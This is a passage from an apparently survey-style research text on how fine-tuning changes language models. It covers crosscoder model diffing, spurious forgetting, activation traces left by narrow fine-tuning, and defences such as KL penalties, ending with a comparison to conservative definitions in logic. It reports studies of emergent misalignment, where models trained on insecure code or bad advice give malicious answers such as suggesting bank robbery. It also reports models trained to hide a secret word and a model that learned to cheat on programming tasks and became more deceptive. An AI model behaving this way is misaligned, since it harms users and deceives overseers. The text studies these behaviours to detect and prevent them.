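Crosscoders can also miss real differences between models. They have a limited number of items, and an item that helps rebuild both models' activations usually reduces the error more than an item that helps rebuild only one model's. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Items in one model's part can't help rebuild the other model's activations, so training can't turn them into shared items.

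They first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than a standard one, especially when the dictionary was small, but it also generally produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one.

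Their comparisons of real models are less relevant to preservation because the models were developed separately. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions in Qwen. In GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known to look for.

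They checked these features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's vector in the activations while the model runs. Adding the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained a linear map between two models' activations, used it to translate each feature, and had another model judge whether steering had the same effect in both. All the main features got the highest score for exclusivity. This doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, Llama may well have learned about Communist Party positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

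Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Whether some of the others appeared depended on the random initialization. In three training runs with the same settings but different initializations, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. In preliminary tests, the method also did not work well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

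### Finding narrow changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version for this case. A model trained on a narrow subject may behave very differently while its activations barely change, so a crosscoder that tries only to rebuild the activations has little to gain from representing the change. Delta-Crosscoder also has to predict the difference between the two models' activations. If a and b are the base and updated activations, z holds the strengths of the items, and the matrices contain the items' vectors, the additional error is

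$$\left\|(b-a)-\left(W_{\text{updated}}-W_{\text{base}}\right)z\right\|^2$$

This term excludes the fifth of the dictionary reserved for shared features, so the remaining items have to account for the difference. The researchers also had each model write answers to 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which makes systematic differences easier to detect.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with up to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned to treat a false fact as true, hide a secret word, express a preference for cats or give harmful advice. For each model, they took the three features with the largest relative norm in the fine-tuned model and tested them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. They found at least one feature linked to the trained behaviour in all ten models. An earlier design that also sets aside shared features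 succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on about four. Delta-Crosscoder performed about as well as a method that reads activation differences directly, except on the cat-preference model, where it did worse.

Steering often worked in the base model too. One updated model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model normally rejected this claim, but endorsed it when the researchers added the vector for that claim. Kassem and colleagues interpret similar results for harmful advice as evidence that the base model already had the capability but didn't normally use it. The baking result shows that the base model's later layers can act on the vector, but not that the base model ever produced the vector itself, since the researchers supplied it.

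They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every item that wasn't reserved as shared had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so if 0.5 means equal length, the method correctly found no difference. This is an easier test than comparing two models with harmless differences, because the activation difference between identical copies is exactly zero on every input. Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count only cases where the method finds no useful item for a model, which are normally called misses. In most cases, only the top-ranked of the three candidates had any systematic effect.

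### Bypassed capabilities

Feature comparisons suggest that fine-tuning often uses what a model already has, and experiments on lost behaviour suggest the same. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of letters, which let them control exactly what each model learned. In one experiment, the model learned to count how often "a" occurred and saw very few examples of counting "b". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a".

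The model soon did poorly at counting "a". It could have replaced its old method with one that counts "b", but it could also have taken a shortcut by counting "a" and adding 1. If a string contains four "a"s and five "b"s, both methods give five. If it contains four "a"s and two "b"s, the shortcut still gives five, which is wrong. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings with exactly one more "b" than "a", as we would expect if they used the shortcut.

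Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned at a low learning rate, it could count "a" again and became worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the activations. Evidence from retraining was weaker. The model relearned to count "a" in about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model first trained to count "b". With a higher learning rate, the probe recovered the old count less well in some cases, so the old capability doesn't always survive intact.

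They found something similar in models trained to write short children's stories and then fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. One fine-tuning procedure reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on any. When the researchers then trained both models to write twists, the fine-tuned model produced them in 56% of stories after 30 steps and 69% after 300, compared with 31% and 44% for the control. These figures are rough, because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories.

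### Recovery tests on facts

A model may relearn a skill quickly because it had kept the skill or because it is good at learning it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing facts that the model couldn't work out from the retraining data. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on another 20,000 people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

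For the recovery test, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost someone's birthday, practising on other people's birthdays wouldn't bring it back. Yet accuracy on the untrained half was close to 100% after the 150 steps, and still 96% at the end of the new training. The model had kept nearly all the facts but had stopped using them to answer the questions. They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task.

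They traced much of the change to the input embeddings and lowest layers. After sequential training, freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried without stored data reached at most 22%. Even with freezing, most of the original performance was still missing.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples designed to make it absolutely obedient, and its safety score on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of intact knowledge than the biographies provide. The score measures only how often the model avoids complying with harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would also do well. Testing harmless requests, and training a model without safety training on the same ten refusals, would help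 to show whether the model had kept its earlier knowledge or had learned to refuse everything.

### Hidden facts and eroded facts

A model can sometimes recover old facts without further training on old examples. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people. The answers for each group came from a separate list, so, for example, the cities in group A never appeared in group B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's list. Recall of group A collapsed early on, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly from the start.

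The collapse happens because similar questions produce similar activations. Palit and colleagues model the activations for a question as a key of length 1, with a part common to all questions and a part specific to one person. If the overlap between two keys is α, and the average error on the new facts is $\bar\delta$, then training moves the later activations for every old question at approximately the same rate:

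$$\dot h_{\text{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The new answers all come from one list, so the errors on the new facts all push the model towards that list. If the answers come from both lists, the pushes largely cancel.

Suppose that on an old question the right city has a logit of 5, another city on the same list has 3, and the cities on the other list have 2. A common shift that adds 4 to the other list raises its cities to 6, so the model gives one of them. The right city is still 2 ahead of the other city on its own list, so subtracting 4 from the other list restores the answer. If training instead lowers the right city's logit to 1 on this question alone, reversing the common shift doesn't help. Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits from each old question's logits, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

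The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a fixed length. Suppose an activation has a part specific to one person, of length 1, and a common shift of length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is √10, or about 3.16, so rescaling to length 1 shrinks the specific part to about 0.32. Early in training, this shrinking helps with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, shrinking those parts does harm, so training reduces the shift and the old facts become readable again.

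Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model, on facts it knew before fine-tuning. Its recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered, as before, when they taught it random facts about invented people, but never recovered during training when they taught it the manufacturers of real products. They suggest that the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

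Even in that case, most of the old facts were still in the model. The researchers used singular value decomposition to remove the strongest component of the total change to each weight matrix, and the model could then recall most of the lost facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on new facts, the edited model recalled more old ones than the unedited model.

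However, some forgetting is real. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and can't be undone by a common correction. Palit and colleagues studied the mechanism in a simplified two-layer network, where the decline also affected group B, whose facts used the same answers as the new ones. Removing the common shift barely helped group B in that network, but the model trained on invented people kept most of its recall of group B. Masip and colleagues' rebuilt output layers similarly failed to restore most of their image tasks. None of these recovery experiments uses a model with more than 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how much apparent forgetting in larger models is reversible.

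### Predicting side effects

If fine-tuning changes identifiable features, comparing them before and after training might reveal side effects before anyone runs a benchmark. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reviving Your MNEME*, both for fine-tuning and for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They ran the base and updated models on general text, sorted the features by their decoder norms, and used descriptions of the changed features to predict which abilities would suffer. They report up to 95% accuracy across five language models.

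One test removed hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the predictions of which subjects would be affected were more accurate than random choice and than GPT-4o's guesses, which were based on similarity to the training subject. The comparison with GPT-4o matters more, because anyone could guess that removing knowledge of dangerous viruses might harm other knowledge of biology. The 95% is the best result rather than the typical one, and predicting which broad subjects will suffer is easier than predicting which answers will change.

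The method sorts features by decoder norm because the norms separated clearly into base-only, updated-only and shared groups. This separation alone doesn't show that the groups are real. Minder and colleagues saw a similarly clear separation in their L1 crosscoder, but most of its chat-only features failed the check.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system that looks for side effects without using features, by comparing the behaviour of the base and updated models. Comparing behaviour can establish that an output has changed, while comparing features is most useful for suggesting where to look.

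### What a count of new features can show

The number of new features found depends heavily on the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues got a very different number for the same two Gemma models when they changed only the sparsity rule. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's design, the researchers choose the size of the exclusive section before training. A section that takes up five per cent of a 131,072-item dictionary has room for about 6,550 exclusive items, however similar the models are.

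A low count of new items doesn't show that old behaviour has survived. Each of the crosscoder's decoders adds a constant vector to the activations it rebuilds. If fine-tuning shifted a layer's activations by the same amount on every input, the constant in the fine-tuned model's decoder could absorb the whole shift. The crosscoder would then need no new items, even though the shift could hide old facts. A crosscoder trained on a middle layer also can't detect changes that occur only in later layers, and Jain and colleagues found wrappers mostly in the second half of the network.

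A high count of new items does not mean that old behaviour has changed. In the Gemma comparison, 40% of the chat-only items responded mainly to the special tokens that mark where a user's or model's turn begins and ends. Those items may have little effect on text without these tokens. To find out whether a new item disturbs earlier behaviour, a researcher would have to record how often it is active on the earlier tasks, then measure how much the output changes when its contribution is removed.

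## Can a narrow lesson change behaviour on unrelated inputs?

Benchmarks for forgetting mostly test whether a model can still do what it did before. A model could pass all of them and still behave differently on questions unrelated to its training. To look for such changes, some researchers compare a model's activations on ordinary text before and after training on a narrow subject. Others ask the updated model open-ended questions and count the harmful answers.

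### Traces in ordinary text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran base and updated models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the updated model's, then averaged the differences across samples. Averaging cancels what is specific to each text and leaves the shift they share. For example, if three texts give differences of (0.5, 0.1), (0.3, −0.2) and (0.4, 0.1), the average is (0.4, 0).

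They interpreted this shift in two main ways. In the first, Patchscope, they gave the updated model a prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and the same word. They replaced the activation at the last token with a multiple of the shift and checked which words the model predicted next. The prompt's pattern makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the inserted activation represents. In the second, they steered the updated model with the shift while it answered ordinary requests.

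The predicted words for a model trained to give risky financial advice included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences, and its predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and what it had learned.

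To check that they weren't reading meaning into the words, the researchers had GPT-5 examine 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned a false fact, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word and one preferred cats. GPT-5 had to describe what each model had been trained to do, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A description needed the general idea to get a 2 and specific details to get a higher grade.

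| Evidence available to the investigator | Prompts it could send to the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and sample answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and sample answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Sample answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An investigator who could see only the models' answers usually failed, even with 50 prompts, so someone chatting with such a model might notice nothing unusual.

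The outputs on unrelated text may still have changed. In a further test on small models that had learned false facts, the researchers removed the shift and measured the effect on the models' predictions. At every token, they replaced the part of the updated model's activation that lies along the shift with the base model's value. For example, if the shift points along the first axis, an updated activation of (1.3, 0.7) and a base activation of (0.9, 0.6) give (0.9, 0.7).

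In the Qwen and Llama models, this made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data but better on ordinary pretraining text. The shift must therefore have been making predictions on unrelated text worse on average. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions on unrelated text became slightly worse, but replacing other directions worsened them about as much, so the test is inconclusive for that model. These results are average losses, which don't measure how many answers would look different to a user.

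Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a constant push towards baking reduces the error on all of them, and the training data includes no other text on which that push would increase the error. To test this, they mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the investigator's average grade no longer rose above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 reduced the trace to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false fact less well.

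Broad training seems to leave much less of a trace. The researchers found little or none when they compared pretrained models with their chat versions, and only a weak one in models adapted to medical, food or satellite images. Models trained with LoRA, which restricts the weight change, had nearly as strong a trace as fully fine-tuned ones. A developer who teaches a concept only from examples on one subject should therefore expect some shift on other text.

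### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

Some narrow lessons can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated inputs. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They tested models on 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a stricter rule than the original study's. If an answer was incoherent, they sampled another.

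The researchers also trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. All eight subjects produced more misalignment than insecure code did. For every subject, including code, they also trained a control model on correct answers, and none of the controls became misaligned. In these experiments, the wrong answers caused the misalignment, rather than the subject or the fine-tuning itself.

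The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and much weaker in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Later work by Turner and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, used other training data and reached a rate of 40% in a model with 14 billion weights.

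Forgotten safety training can't fully explain why a narrow lesson makes a model broadly misaligned, because this also happens to a model that never had such training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, but these came from a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version.

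Reinforcement learning didn't prevent the effect either. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it also became misaligned on unrelated questions. Training on a model's own answers may keep it close to its earlier behaviour when the reward is for correct answers, but this result shows that it doesn't do so for every reward.

### A character the model already had

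Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many kinds of character from their pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes a malicious character more active because such a character would give those answers, and the model then shows that character's other habits too.

A simplified example shows why the training data can't prevent this. Suppose the base model answers like an ordinary assistant 99% of the time and like a malicious character 1% of the time. The assistant writes insecure code in 5% of its answers to coding requests, and the character in 90%. On other questions, the assistant never gives a harmful answer and the character does so 40% of the time. Here are two ways of learning to write more insecure code:

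| | Insecure code on coding requests | Harmful answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| General change: the character's share rises to 50% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Narrow change: the assistant's insecure code rises to 47% | 47.5% | 0.4% |

Both changes fit the training data equally well, and nothing in the data favours the narrow one.

The researchers looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They had trained it on the model's activations on pretraining text, so its features describe what GPT-4o represented before the fine-tuning. This avoids one problem with crosscoders, which can make an old feature look new, but the method can't find a feature that fine-tuning created from scratch.

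The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity on the 44 prompts had risen most and tested each by steering. Ten had the strongest effect on misalignment. They named the most influential one "toxic persona" because in pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others are active on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

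This is good evidence that the feature can cause misalignment, although the researchers chose the ten features for their effect on the same prompts they used to report the results. The feature also doesn't account for everything the models learned. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, even though most of the training data consisted of factual errors. Kassem and colleagues also used Delta-Crosscoder to find a feature for sexualised role-play, manipulation and risky finance in an openly available model trained on bad advice, and gave it the same name.

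The fine-tuning weakened other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the features whose activity fell most, many of which respond to advice and explanations. The feature with the largest drop is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it by steering brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing such features in the original model usually did much less to make it malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen existing features that promote harmful answers and weaken existing ones that suppress them.

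A little further training can make the answers harmless again. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But neither procedure necessarily restored the original model. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so it had kept part of the narrow lesson even though its general behaviour had nearly recovered.

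### Keeping a lesson narrow

A model can evidently write insecure code without being malicious elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. They found no run that fitted the training data at least as well as another while leaving the model clearly better aligned on other questions. In most of their experiments, models became more misaligned as they fitted the training data better.

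Kaczér and colleagues summarise an explanation from Soligo and colleagues (2026): becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject, and the result is more stable. Similarly, in the two-weight network, gradient descent moves the weights from (1, 0) to (2, 1), a distance of 1.41, whereas the solution that preserves the old output, (1, 2), is 2 away. Gradient descent takes the shorter route because the training error doesn't penalise changing the old output.

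Soligo and colleagues made it more costly by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the base model in other domains. In general form, the training objective becomes

$$\text{error on the new task} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{updated}\,\|\,\text{base})\text{ on other inputs}$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With this penalty, a model can learn the narrow lesson without the general one.

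The effect of the penalty depends heavily on which inputs it is applied to. In the example with the malicious character, the general and narrow changes produce the same share of insecure code. Counting only whether code is secure, both have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model on coding requests. A penalty on those requests is therefore the same for both changes and only discourages the model from learning the lesson. On other questions, counting only whether an answer is harmful, the general change has a divergence of 0.61 nats and the narrow change has none. A penalty on those questions favours the narrow change without discouraging the model from learning the lesson.

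The results from Kaczér and colleagues fit this reasoning. They fine-tuned models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and applied the KL penalty to the training data itself. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the models learning the narrow behaviour and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the base model's. The table shows how they judged five methods overall.

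| Method | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns harmless tasks | Allows the narrow lesson | Answers stay coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on the training data | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Steering towards an "evil" direction during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Telling the model during training that it is evil | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random ordinary examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
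| Mixing in selected ordinary examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third methods use steering or an instruction to make the model give bad answers during training, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce them. The developer removes the steering or the instruction after training. The instruction worked well in the model with 32 billion weights but less well in the one with 7 billion. Steering could also completely prevent a model from learning a task by reinforcement learning.

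The last method chooses ordinary examples that misaligned models find unusually surprising. For each example, the researchers measure the average loss on the answer under the original model and under several deliberately misaligned models. Its score is approximately

$$\frac{\text{loss under misaligned models}-\text{loss under original model}}{\text{loss under original model}}$$

An example with a loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5. One with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores only 0.1, so training on it would do less to counteract the malicious character. The researchers also remove refusals, which tend to score highly, because training on them makes the model answer general questions incoherently.

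This was the best method overall, although Kaczér and colleagues stress that none is perfect. The misaligned models used for scoring came from different datasets from the one under test, so a developer doesn't have to foresee which data will cause side effects. But the developer must know what kind of side effect to look for, so the method offers no obvious protection against a change that nobody has thought to produce deliberately. A KL penalty on other domains doesn't require anyone to specify the side effect, but it does require sample inputs on which the side effect would appear.

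The narrow solution lasts only while something in the training opposes the shift to the general one, so a developer can't apply the penalty once and then stop. Kaczér and colleagues report that when Soligo and colleagues continued training without the penalty, even briefly, the misalignment spread to other subjects again.

When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary, unrelated conversations into three sets of bad advice, the activation trace became weaker, but the models remained almost as misaligned. The choice of subject made much more difference than the mixing did. A weak trace therefore does not guarantee that the model behaves well on unrelated questions.

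The test prompts can also miss a change in the model. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the model still scored zero on the 44 prompts. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on them, although other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

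### How dependable is the effect?

Critics in 2026 mostly accept that narrow training can cause misalignment, but they question how stable it is and what the scores measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning induced misalignment, but that the result was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. Most of this effect depended on response length. When the researchers made the lengths comparable and kept the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

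This finding is a reason to be cautious about other reports of quick recovery, including the one that used 120 examples of secure code, because the correct answers might differ from the bad ones in length or style as well as content. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence for a stable internal sign of misalignment, whereas the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in Wang and colleagues' study from the aligned ones. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a feature found in GPT-4o may not serve as a warning in every model.

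The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge and the threshold. Usually a language model scores each answer, and researchers count answers below a threshold as misaligned. If five answers get alignment scores of 10, 28, 35, 60 and 90, the misalignment rate is 40% with a threshold of 30 and 60% with a threshold of 40. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates change substantially when the same outputs are scored with different judges or thresholds, and that a high rate may partly reflect a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, reports ability and coherence alongside them, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

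Even harmless control data sometimes makes a model misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most highly rated answers also caused some. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people. Some of the change may therefore come from moving a chat model away from its usual style, whatever the new text says. This would fit the finding that restoring the assistant feature makes the answers harmless again.

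The effect also varies widely between questions. In one of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness scores after fine-tuning ranged from 73 on some questions to 99 on others. They could predict 20% to 50% of this variation from the activations that the questions produced before fine-tuning. Training moved the activations for test questions in much the same direction as those for training questions, and the directions tended to be more similar where the two sets of activations had overlapped more beforehand. Questions that people see as unrelated may therefore have overlapping representations in the model.

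## Why is a learned concept unlike a definition in logic?

A logician who defines "even" can prove in a few lines that the definition won't change anything unrelated. But the proof relies on conditions that training doesn't normally meet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two traditional demands on a definition, which also appear in Patrick Suppes's textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1957). Conservativeness requires that the definition not make any new theorems provable in the old vocabulary. Eliminability requires every sentence containing the new word to have an equivalent without it. If the new word is "even", for instance, "The sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "if x = u + u for some u and y = v + v for some v, then x + y = w + w for some w".

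A new word can be conservative without being eliminable. Suppose we add a name, c, to a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stipulate only that c is greater than 10. This proves nothing new in the old vocabulary, because the old theory already proves that such numbers exist. But "c is even" has no equivalent in the old vocabulary, since c could be 11 or 12. The word "true" is a more important example. Adding to arithmetic every statement of the form "'1 + 1 = 2' is true if and only if 1 + 1 = 2" gives a conservative extension, but Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula can replace the word.

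### Why a definition is safe

In the proof, a model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the theory's axioms true. This is the logician's sense of "model", unrelated to neural networks. In ordinary (first-order) logic, a theory proves exactly those sentences that are true in all its models.

Suppose someone uses the definition of "even" to prove a sentence A that doesn't contain the word. In any model of the old theory, we can let "even" apply to just those objects x for which x = y + y for some y. The objects and the meanings of plus and equals haven't changed, so the old axioms are still true. The definition is also true, because we chose the meaning of "even" to fit it. A follows from the old axioms and the definition, so A is true. But A doesn't contain "even", so it was already true before we gave that word a meaning. A is therefore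 true in every model of the old theory, so the old theory could already prove it.

The proof fails for "let c be the greatest number" because no ordinary whole number could serve as the meaning of c. The stipulation implies that some number is at least as large as every number, a false statement that doesn't mention c. On the traditional account, a name can therefore be defined only if the old theory already proves that exactly one thing fits the description. The same words would be harmless in a theory of the hours on a clock face, where 12 fits.

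Arthur Prior gave a more extreme example of failure in 1960. Some philosophers held that rules of inference alone could give a logical word its meaning, so he introduced the word "tonk" with two rules. The first, borrowed from "or", lets us infer "A tonk B" from A. The second, borrowed from "and", lets us infer B from "A tonk B". From "2 is even" we can then infer "2 is even tonk 3 is even", and from that, "3 is even". The same two steps lead from any sentence to any other.

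Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that rules can define a logical word, but only given what already follows from what. The new rules must not let us derive one old sentence from another unless we could do so before, and tonk's rules break this condition. We also reach a contradiction if we try to give tonk a meaning, as we did with "even". If A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

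### Where a trained network differs

The definition of "even" is a separate axiom. Adding it doesn't alter the old axioms, so every old proof is still a proof. Even an axiom that adds too much to a theory, such as the one about the greatest number, can't make it lose a theorem. Fine-tuning usually has no separate place for a new concept and changes the same weights that produced the old behaviour, which is more like rewriting the axioms than adding one. Forgetting therefore has no counterpart among non-conservative extensions. The closest counterpart to such an extension is a model that starts giving answers it wouldn't have given before, whether these are improvements on earlier tasks or harmful answers after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

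In the proof, we choose a meaning for "even" without changing the meanings of plus and equals. In a network, training can change the old feature vectors and readouts. Even if they stay fixed, a new feature can affect an old readout whenever an old input contains that feature. This interference happens because a layer has limited space. Logic has no such limit, so we can define as many new predicates as we like over the same objects, but a new feature in a full layer has to take some of the capacity allocated to old ones.

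A learned concept may also have no exact paraphrase, as plug-in evaluation suggested for the "like" word. For "even", we can prove preservation by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs, but we can't do this for a word that has no exact paraphrase.

Teaching by example is closer to what philosophers call ostensive definition, in which someone points to a thing and names it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". The old language may have no other way to refer to that insect, so it can be impossible to replace the name with existing words. An ostensive definition can also fail to be conservative. What a new embedding represents depends on the examples and the base model, much as what "Charlie" refers to depends on what the speaker can see.

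A theory in logic either proves a sentence or doesn't, but an update to a network can change a probability by any amount, so someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. A network can also get one question wrong and still get the next one right, whereas in classical logic a single contradiction makes every sentence provable.

But small changes to a model can add up. AlphaEdit's protection gradually failed as the edits accumulated. By contrast, a logician can add 10,000 definitions, and the final theory will still be conservative over the first. If it proves a sentence in the original vocabulary, that sentence stays provable as we remove the definitions one at a time, starting with the last.

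The last difference is in the evidence that earlier behaviour is preserved. The logician's proof covers every old sentence, including those nobody has thought of. For most trained networks, researchers have only a sample of old inputs and a bound on how often the behaviour could have changed.

### What frozen weights restore

Freezing the old weights restores some of these conditions. For each method, the table shows which inputs a proof of preservation covers and whether adding more concepts makes the problem worse.

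| Method | Inputs the proof covers | Does the risk grow with each addition? |
|---|---|---|
| New word that the model can read but not write, with all old weights frozen | All text without a new word | No |
| Frozen base model with a switched module | All text on which the switch stays exactly off | Yes, if each addition can turn the switch on by mistake |
| Null-space editing | Inputs with protected keys, often only approximately | Yes |
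| Copied units that training then changes | None after the first training step | Yes |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | Yes |

The new word comes closest to a definition because it is a separate addition and its guarantee does not depend on sampling or a chosen tolerance. But none of these methods provides an exact paraphrase.

A new word added to a frozen model still has a weaker guarantee than a definition in logic. The logician's result covers proofs that use "even" to reach a theorem stated only with plus and equals. The guarantee for a frozen model covers only text in which the new word never appears. If the model can write the word while working through a question, its final answer might change, even when neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Preventing the model from writing the word avoids this, but then the model can't use its new concept to reason about old questions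 unless the user types the word.

### Adding items to a dictionary of features

Unlike definitions, the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary often come to represent something different when the dictionary is enlarged, even though the language model they describe doesn't change. If each item simply named a feature of the model, a larger dictionary would keep the old names and add new ones.

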